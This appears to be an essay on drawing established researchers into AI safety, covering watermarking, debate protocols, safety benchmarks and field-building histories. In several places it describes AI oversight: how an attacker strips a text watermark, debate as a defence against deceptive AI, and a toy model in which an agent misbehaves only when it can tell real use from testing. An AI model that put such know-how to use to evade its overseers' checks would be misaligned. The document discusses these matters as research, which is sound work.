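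Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained much higher than their concern about extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The researchers do not seem to have set out to help advocates of AI risk. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but complains that Hoes dismissively called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing it.

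The sample is large and the random assignment makes the result hard to explain away, so an advocate can fairly tell a sceptical sociologist that the psychological version of the claim has failed its best test. But the experiments measured what members of the public said shortly after reading headlines, not what legislators put on an agenda, which stories an editor drops, or where a foundation sends its money. Sinha and O'Sullivan are mostly writing about these decisions, where one issue can crowd out another more easily than it does in people's private worries.

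There is also some evidence that talk of extinction helps advocates' cause less than they hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But they studied the general public, and several of them work for campaigning organisations, so it is uncertain what their findings imply for a conversation with a professor.

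Advocates who take this objection seriously will stop describing bias or surveillance as minor problems. They aren't minor to the people they harm, and the case for AI risk doesn't depend on saying they are. Some remedies, such as outside audits and incident reports, would expose discriminatory systems as well as deceptive ones. Others compete for the same money. A dean who can fund only one professorship has to choose between algorithmic fairness and AI safety, and the colleague who loses will probably not be reassured much by an experiment about headlines.

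## Turning the concern into a research problem in the expert's own field

Researchers who accept the case for AI risk rarely go on to work on it. Some of Vael Gates's interviewees wanted a more specific research question first, which is reasonable. Given only the goal of keeping advanced AI under human control, a complexity theorist wouldn't know what to prove, an economist wouldn't know what to model, and neither would know when they had finished.

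Work on a vague problem is also hard to publish. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes this difficulty in a neighbouring area, the use of AI on social problems. One participant said that a doctoral student on such a project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while other students publish three papers a year. Another had added trivial theorems to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers. These are a few people's recollections of applied work, but someone who leaves an established topic for AI safety probably faces similar pressures. Some of the most useful work may also bring the least credit. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), safety claims need people who try to break them, but mainstream AI offers weak incentives to replicate or break published results.

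Money and reputation also discourage experts. A tenured professor can risk an odd paper, but a doctoral student who co-writes it needs a salary now and a job later. Scott Aaronson, whose position was secure, still waited to engage until he could point to GPT-3. Stating the problem in the terms of the expert's own field eases several of these difficulties, because that field already has journals, grant panels and colleagues who can recognise a good answer.

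### From a fear to a problem

The translation usually takes five steps:

1. Name the feared failure in a sentence, without using the word "alignment".
2. Find something in the expert's field that resembles it.
3. State the assumptions and what would count as success.
4. Show a first result, however small, that a specialist can check.
5. Explain how a full solution would reduce the risk, and which dangers it would leave alone.

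Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI roughly fits this pattern. The concern was that people could pass off AI-written text as human, for example to cheat in an exam or spread propaganda. He borrowed the pseudorandom function from cryptography, which produces numbers that look random to anyone without a secret key. A language model gives each possible next token a probability *p* and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, the function uses the preceding tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*). Each token is still chosen with probability *p*, so readers don't notice a difference. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, and someone with the key can detect this pattern over a few hundred words.

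The goal was precise enough that other people could try to prove it impossible. In a 2023 paper called "Watermarks in the Sand", Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no such watermark can withstand a determined attacker under two assumptions: the attacker can tell whether a text is still good, and can make small random changes that often keep it good. The attacker repeats these changes, discarding any that spoil the text, until the watermark is gone. A watermark may still catch a lazy student, but a government shouldn't rely on one to detect foreign propaganda.

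Step 5 matters here because even a perfect watermark would do little about loss of control. An expert can also move on from the first problem translated into their field. At OpenAI, Barak has worked on training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, which draws much less on complexity theory.

### Debate as a question in complexity theory

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of. If a system knows far more than its judges, they may reward answers that only look right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to prevent this. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each system tries only to win. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy because the opponent can expose a lie.

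To see how much such a judge could learn, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, which is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of "practical".

A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle the problems in a class called P. If a single prover gives the judge an answer to check, the judge can settle problems in the larger class NP. For example, finding the factors of a large number may be hard, but the judge only needs to multiply the proposed factors. A prover can't cheat, because no false answer passes the check. In symbols, the judge *H* accepts a question *q* if there is some answer *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1.

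Other claims have no known proof short enough to check. Suppose Alice says that White can force a win from some position in a board game. Showing White's first move isn't enough, because White must be able to win against every possible reply. In a debate, Bob chooses the reply. Alice is right if there is a move *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly all theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

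The judge sees only one line of play out of a vast number. That is enough if both sides play perfectly, because Alice can win that line only if she had an answer to everything Bob might have tried.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split her count, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second and asks her to split that range too. After six rounds, Alice has to claim that 91 is prime, and the judge checks that 91 = 7 × 13. The judge has done some addition and tested one number. A debate about the number of primes with up to 1,000 binary digits would take about 1,000 rounds, while checking every number would take 2^1000 tests.

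Their first experiment was much more modest. An image classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

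### From the theorem to real models

Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake, but real judges may believe whatever they want to hear. The approach also depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show where this holds.

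In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a serious obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may split a false claim into many parts, one of which must be wrong, without either side being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives testing for primes as an example. Suppose Alice says a 600-digit number is prime and lists thousands of ranges that supposedly contain no factor. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ranges must contain a factor. But finding it could require factoring the number, which may be far beyond his ability, and then he can't show the judge where Alice lied.

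Researchers have since made the debaters more realistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, limited them to polynomial time, though this covered fewer problems. In the 2025 work, Bob no longer has to find the false part. He gives each part a probability, and Alice must show which probability is wrong. This avoids obfuscation if the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors, but the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

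In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtained a guarantee that holds for every question. In their example, Alice claims that most of the research papers on a subject support some claim, say 66 out of 99. If she is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. Ten independent checks would catch her about 94 per cent of the time. If she had said 50 of the 99, a single false example could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she offers an argument that fragile.

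The fragility in this example is 4. If every part of an argument splits into 99 more parts, five levels deep, an exhaustive check covers about 9.5 billion claims. With fragility 4 at each level, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate out of 4^5, or 1,024, so a few thousand repeats would usually be enough. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that people can question but not inspect. A long proof in which every step is essential remains fragile by this measure, so the protocol doesn't help much with it.

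The judge's time may be a smaller obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one alleged mistake. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 locate the gate and three give its inputs and output. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

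A complexity theorist might ask why anyone needs two debaters. A theorem from the early 1990s shows that one untrusted prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE by answering random questions. But the proof relies on access to the inner workings of the computation, and nobody can write out human judgement as an algorithm. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) solved this problem for some cases, including computations whose output stays the same when a few of the human answers are wrong. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Their research was supported by the Alignment Project, a fund run by an institute whose own staff work on debate, which is a good sign for outside criticism.

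Tests on real models lag behind the theory. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, found mixed results when the debaters had no extra information. It is easier to set up an experiment in which the debaters know more than the judge than one in which they reason better, but the original worry was mainly about models that reason better.

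If debate worked, training would be less likely to reward convincing falsehoods. But companies might still not use it, and a system that argues honestly in training might still behave differently once it has access to real computers.

Debate has done well at interesting outsiders. Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, who has twice won the Gödel Prize in theoretical computer science, co-wrote the work on judges' time. That work also gives theorists an open problem in their own field, since showing that a judge must read slightly more bits for certain problems would improve on the best known lower bounds on circuit size. The fragility measure is closely related to one Aaronson defined in a 2008 paper on quantum computing, and his grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported a member of Li's team.

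### A case from economics and one from mathematics

Economists have long studied how to get good behaviour from someone who knows things you don't. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying this work to AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One of their topics is "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to make an AI system forget.

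A toy model, which is not theirs, shows why forgetting might matter. Suppose an AI agent gains 10 points by misbehaving in real use and loses 90 if it misbehaves in a test. If it can't tell the two apart, misbehaving loses it points on average once more than 10 per cent of its tasks are tests. If it can, no number of tests will deter it from misbehaving in real use. An agent that remembers earlier tests may learn to recognise them, so erasing its memory could restore the deterrent. An economist can work out how much testing this would take and how much less useful the forgetting would make the agent. It is harder to justify the assumption that the agent weighs gains and losses in this way.

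The mathematical case starts from another worry, that two neural networks can give the same answers in training but behave differently afterwards, like the agent that learned to go to a place instead of finding the coin. In singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, the corresponding object is the set of parameter settings that fit the data equally well. This set may be a single point in a simple statistical model, but in a neural network it has folds and crossings, which geometers call singularities.

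Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If its error is *a*² + *b*², only about 0.008 per cent of all settings have an error below 0.0001. If its error is *a*²*b*², either number can take any value as long as the other is close to zero, so about 5.6 per cent of settings qualify, some 700 times as many. The learning coefficient measures how fast the set of low-error settings shrinks as the permitted error falls. Watanabe proved that this coefficient helps determine which solution Bayesian learning prefers. Between two solutions that fit equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient.

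Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked at the University of Melbourne, and his colleagues estimated a local version of this coefficient while small language models were training. They found distinct stages at which the models' internal structure changed. If the method scales up, it might reveal when a large model acquires a new way of solving problems. But Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, and companies train their models differently. A change in the coefficient also doesn't show whether the model has learned something dangerous.

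### Agendas written for outsiders

Someone who doesn't know how to frame AI risk as a problem in the expert's field can start from a published agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) became a model for later ones. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they treated AI risk as a problem of accidents, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover its camera so that it sees no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time for, try something dangerous while exploring, or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in. Machine learning researchers could start experimenting on all five problems with the tools they had, without first settling arguments about superintelligence.

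The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, added funding and sought researchers from well beyond machine learning. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a copy of the call for proposals, covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Its topics run from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then complexity theory, economics and game theory, and probabilistic methods. The institute also published separate guides, such as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025). The UK government named the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser among the advisers and offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

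The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding had by then grown from over £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 per project if the 60 projects shared all of it. The number of applications suggests that the lack of money and of a defined topic had been real obstacles, but academics apply for grants for many reasons, so an application is weak evidence of concern about AI risk.

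The fund has been less dependable than a professor planning three years of work would want. The awards announcement promised a new round for summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting that May with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It is broader than the other two and easier for a non-mathematician to use. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and making society more resilient. A biologist can find DNA-order screening and studies of how much AI helps a would-be attacker, and a psychologist can find trials of chatbots' effects on mental health.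 An accompanying report on AI agents covers limited permissions and the ability to interrupt a system, which a safety engineer would recognise.

| Agenda | Best suited to | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | Machine learning researchers | Five problems with suggested experiments | Predates language models and modern agents |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Theorists, economists and cognitive scientists, among others | Specific questions, grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing and advice | No similar round likely in 2026 |
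| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Applied scientists, engineers and funders | A broad map of current priorities | Many entries are goals that still need a success criterion |

### Does translation just relabel old work?

An expert who wants a grant can work backwards, starting with research already under way and looking for a danger to attach to it. The forum commenter who imagined a university adding "AGI safety" to a press release had this in mind. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) name grant applications as one source of the problem, along with companies' public relations and the habit of calling any work by a famous safety researcher "safety".

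They tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined language models' results on 12 ability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, which explained about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score, scoring each benchmark so that higher meant safer.

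| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on overseeing stronger systems | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
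| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and concentrate on problems that bigger models alone won't solve.

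Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the study, raised the good objection that a correlation across models may reflect how the industry developed rather than what the test measures, because more capable models tend to be newer and developers may also have given them more safety training. Choosing different models could also change the result. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point.

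Ren and colleagues also criticise scalable oversight, the field that includes debate, because researchers there often use QuALITY and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and scores on both track capability. This criticism is only partly fair. A model's own score on QuALITY doesn't show whether debate works. The relevant figure is how much more accurate a weak judge becomes after listening to a debate, with the models held constant, and Khan's experiment measured that. But Ren and colleagues have a point about where the methods lead, because research that helps people check AI can also make AI more capable. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training in mathematics that already uses a debate-like method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

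Later audits suggest that the label "safety" is also unreliable in other ways. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. One popular bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other bias tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a test that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. They also found an apparent trade-off between two other safety tests among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it vanished when they looked at 18 models. Any result from a few dozen models should therefore be treated with caution,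 including that of the original safetywashing study.

A broad definition of safety can be honest. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, finds work on a wide range of risks and argues against treating the field as mainly about extinction. A specialist in making image classifiers reliable can fairly call that safety research. The problem arises when a funder worried about loss of control pays for this work without asking how it relates to that risk.

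One way to tell translating the concern from relabelling existing work is to ask whether the concern changed the problem. It did in the debate research, where theorists already had a powerful theorem about single provers but had to look for something else because human judgement is a black box. A funder should be suspicious of a proposal that would read the same without its paragraph on AI risk, though an old method sometimes does fit a new problem unchanged.

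Funders can also ask what result would convince the applicant that the approach doesn't reduce the risk. The UK AI Security Institute assessed applications for relevance and worked with shortlisted teams on how their research would lead to safer AI. It hasn't reported how many of the 60 projects would have gone ahead anyway under another name.

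## Building a research community that established experts will join

A written agenda gives a professor a topic, and a grant from a program like the Alignment Project gives them some money, but neither provides colleagues who can check the work. Field-building means deliberately creating a research community through people, funding, meetings, journals and training.

### What a new movement needs

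The best-known theory of how such communities form comes from two sociologists. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, looked at groups that organise to change what researchers in some area believe or do, against the area's prevailing expectations. They drew on movements that succeeded and others that failed, and proposed four conditions:

1. High-status researchers have a complaint about the direction of their field.
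2. The movement can get resources such as jobs, research money, rare equipment and prestige.
3. Its members have places where they can meet potential recruits repeatedly.
4. They describe their ideas in terms that fit what people in the field already care about.

The first condition makes a movement more likely to appear, and the other three make it more likely to succeed.

People worried about AI took an early interest in this work. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Frickel who might use the theory. Frickel suggested academics who want to change their field's direction. He called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". In his view, ideas win when their champions build alliances, so a good idea is necessary but not enough. An expert may find this unsettling, because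 a false idea could also meet the four conditions for spreading.

The theory has other limits. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, criticizes it for containing few concrete mechanisms. The theory's conditions are also loose enough that someone who knows how a movement ended can usually find them present or missing. Frickel himself warned that a detailed study of one case doesn't produce general knowledge.

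That warning applies to every case below. Many come from *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). Muehlhauser, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, chose fields that resembled AI risk research and had good written histories. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work, but he had no count of the fields where funders used them and nothing happened. A handful of chosen cases can suggest what to try or avoid, but can't show what caused a field to grow.

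### Two fields whose neighbours shut them out

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced molecular nanotechnology to the public in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). It described "assemblers", tiny machines that would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Drexler had published a short technical paper in 1981, but his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, did not appear until 1992. By then journalists had made the idea famous, along with his warning that self-copying assemblers might run out of control.

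Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms moving at once, so an assembler would need more "fingers" than could fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the protein-making machinery in cells) already build molecules without them. Smalley answered that these work in water and can't make materials such as steel, and asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange in December 2003, which ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children.

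Smalley won the contest for institutional support. According to Muehlhauser, the American government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which now makes up most of what people call nanotechnology. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing would achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

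The crystallographer Ned Seeman pursued a related goal with less publicity than Drexler. He spent about 20 years working out how to build structures from DNA, and by the early 2000s the methods were good enough to make devices such as tiny DNA "walkers". Many new groups then joined the field. But Seeman had also picked a material that turned out to work, so comparing the two men doesn't show how much publicity hurt Drexler.

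Cryonics had even worse relations with neighbouring fields. Its supporters preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and the mid-2010s. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed a professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged a California licensing board to investigate. Muehlhauser took most of this from a history by a cryonicist, and the cryobiologists might tell it differently.

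Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. However, he was very uncertain that any of this slowed either field, because doubts about whether the technology could work might fully explain why scientists rejected it. Chemists who think a machine is chemically impossible would reject it however its advocates behaved.

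AI ethics is a neighbouring field of this kind for AI safety. People in AI ethics often object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and some ethics researchers see the alignment community as better funded and better organised. Companies that now spend heavily on alignment earlier fired some ethics researchers for raising concerns. An AI safety advocate who calls ethics researchers' work trivial is behaving as the cryonicists did, whatever effect that had on cryonics.

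### A laureate's essay on cooling the planet

Climate engineering had the kind of high-status critic that Frickel and Gross describe. Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* in August 2006 that scientists should study putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He would have preferred governments to cut emissions enough to make this unnecessary, but he thought that looked like "a pious wish".

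Many climate scientists had avoided the subject because they feared that a possible remedy would weaken the case for cutting emissions, and some colleagues opposed publishing the essay. The journal printed it alongside several commentaries, including one by Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who supported research.

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had already suggested the idea in the 1970s, and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller promoted it in the 1990s, but neither set off a comparable wave of research. Crutzen's standing among atmospheric scientists probably helped. Growing frustration over emissions may also have helped, as may the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree and gave researchers real data on the effects of sulphur.

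The Royal Society published a major assessment of geoengineering in 2009, and in 2011 climate modelling groups agreed on standard simulations so they could compare results. One of the organisers was Alan Robock of Rutgers University, whose 2008 list of 20 reasons why geoengineering might be a bad idea became the basis of a research programme.

Agreement did not extend to outdoor experiments. A Harvard team planned a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021, only to test its equipment, but cancelled it after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The team ended the whole project in 2024. In January 2022 more than 60 academics called for an international agreement against using the technology, spending public money to develop it, or testing it outdoors. Three years later a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor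 tests. Crutzen got established experts to study and criticise the idea, but he did not get them to agree on it.

### Mirror life, where some proponents changed sides

Many of life's molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, but organisms normally use only one. All known life has right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Most scientists who had considered the question thought that such an organism would interact little with ordinary life and so be harmless, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post from December 2024. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded work towards such an organism, some of it as recently as 2019.

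That month 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. Some of the signatories, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror life and changed their minds after examining the danger more closely. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to do so. But slides on the National Academies website show that the group wanted research on mirror-image molecules for medicines to continue, so most chemists in the area had little to lose by agreeing.

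Support spread quickly. In 2025 a conference at Asilomar in California produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly showed it to be safe. The warning also found support at a meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and policymakers among the supporters of safeguards. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a governance workshop that more than 125 people attended in October 2025. The US National Academies published the proceedings of their own workshop as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) records a discussion of the subject by diplomats and funders.

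Binding rules have come more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, publicly questioned in 2025 whether anyone should stop work on the molecules. The Carnegie Endowment has convened a working group to recommend policies.

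The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, set up to promote the discussion, helped pay for the October workshop and supports the Carnegie group's secretariat, so the meetings aren't fully independent signs of interest. Mirror biology was also an unusually easy case. No group was known to be still trying to build a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus, and experts thought success was 10 to 30 years away. A biologist could give up the goal and lose little, whereas an AI researcher who accepts a comparable warning may have to oppose their employer's main product.

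### The Puerto Rico conference and its grants

AI safety's nearest equivalent to these founding moments was a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a young American non-profit, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk attended, and Nate Soares later described the meeting as the start of serious academic attention to AI risk.

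The institute then published an open letter with a list of research priorities, which Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Daniel Dewey had initially drafted. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey worked, counted more than 5,000 signatories, including influential academics and people at Google DeepMind and Facebook. The letter asked for AI that was "robust and beneficial", which a computer scientist could support without believing that AI might cause human extinction. This made the wording good framing in Frickel and Gross's sense, but it also means the signatures are poor evidence of what the signatories thought about the risk.

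Musk gave $10 million for research, and the Future of Life Institute invited proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to what it saw as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on the subject. Nearly 300 applicants competed, or over 300 according to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), and 37 teams won grants. The institute announced about $7 million in grants in July 2015, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now lists $6.5 million, an average of about $176,000 per team.

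The application process probably put off some of the people it was meant to attract. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants complained that the money didn't justify the length of the application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's advanced AI, was under-represented among the winners.

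About a year and a half into the projects, the institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, figures that come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). The second number sounds more impressive than it is, because it includes workshops in which grantees merely took part. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is more informative about the projects:

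| Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme | 9 |
| Policy and strategy work, some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
| Work by people in the effective altruism community, who might have done something similar anyway | 8 |
| Training programmes that Open Philanthropy later funded itself | 2 |
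| Not classified | 8 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many AI safety researchers belong to it. About a third of the projects looked both useful and new to the reviewers, but they had not studied the projects in depth. Their foundation had also helped to fund the programme, and the institute's staff read the reviewers' document before publication. The reviewers had also become more worried that applicants would attach a safety label to work they would have done anyway.

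The indirect effects may have been larger than the effects of the papers. An official at the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of university research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out only months before the conference, and AI was improving fast, so nobody can say how much attention the subject would have received without the conference.

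### The Alignment Workshops

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University invited 80 machine learning researchers to a two-day workshop in San Francisco. *Alignment Workshop talks* lists a deliberately mixed programme. Paul Christiano spoke about how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover, Boaz Barak argued for focusing on the medium term, and Scott Aaronson discussed hidden backdoors in language models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has run the later workshops, usually alongside a large machine learning conference.

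| Place | Date | Conference alongside | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2023 | None | 80 |
| New Orleans | December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Singapore | April 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 |
| San Diego | December 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| London | March 2026 | None | Over 200 |
| Seoul | July 2026 | ICML | Nearly 200 |

All the figures after the first come from FAR.AI's own accounts: Tan (2024), in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, for New Orleans; *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025); *AI in 2025* for San Diego; *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026); and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). There was also a workshop in Vienna in 2024.

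Funding has grown faster than attendance. Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or roughly $1,100 per participant. In April 2024 it gave $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's wider programme of events and outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024). Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records a further grant a year later, totalling $6.65 million over two years.

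It is much harder to say what the workshops have achieved. Tan calls the New Orleans meeting "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream" but doesn't report any resulting papers, collaborations or changes in research agendas, and nobody seems to have tracked what the participants did afterwards. According to the workshop programmes, at least four people (Sam Bowman, Roger Grosse, Been Kim and Zico Kolter) spoke in San Francisco and again in New Orleans ten months later. This is a small sign that they found the meetings worthwhile, though organisers tend to invite speakers who are already interested.

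*My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026), an independent account by one participant, describes the London meeting from the point of view of a newcomer who had worked in physics and industry. Lim had three or four scheduled conversations a day. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then criticised Lim's project as if reviewing a paper, and over coffee someone else suggested a possible collaboration. Frickel and Gross consider this kind of repeated contact with potential recruits important, but Lim was already on an AI safety fellowship and needed little persuading.

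The programme has also included established sceptics. In London, the Oxford professor Christopher Summerfield, who also works with the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming", in which systems secretly pursue their own aims, with 1970s studies that tried to teach language to apes. He argued that circular methods may make scheming research misleading. The audience included researchers who study scheming and others able to judge his argument.

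### Recruiting from other disciplines

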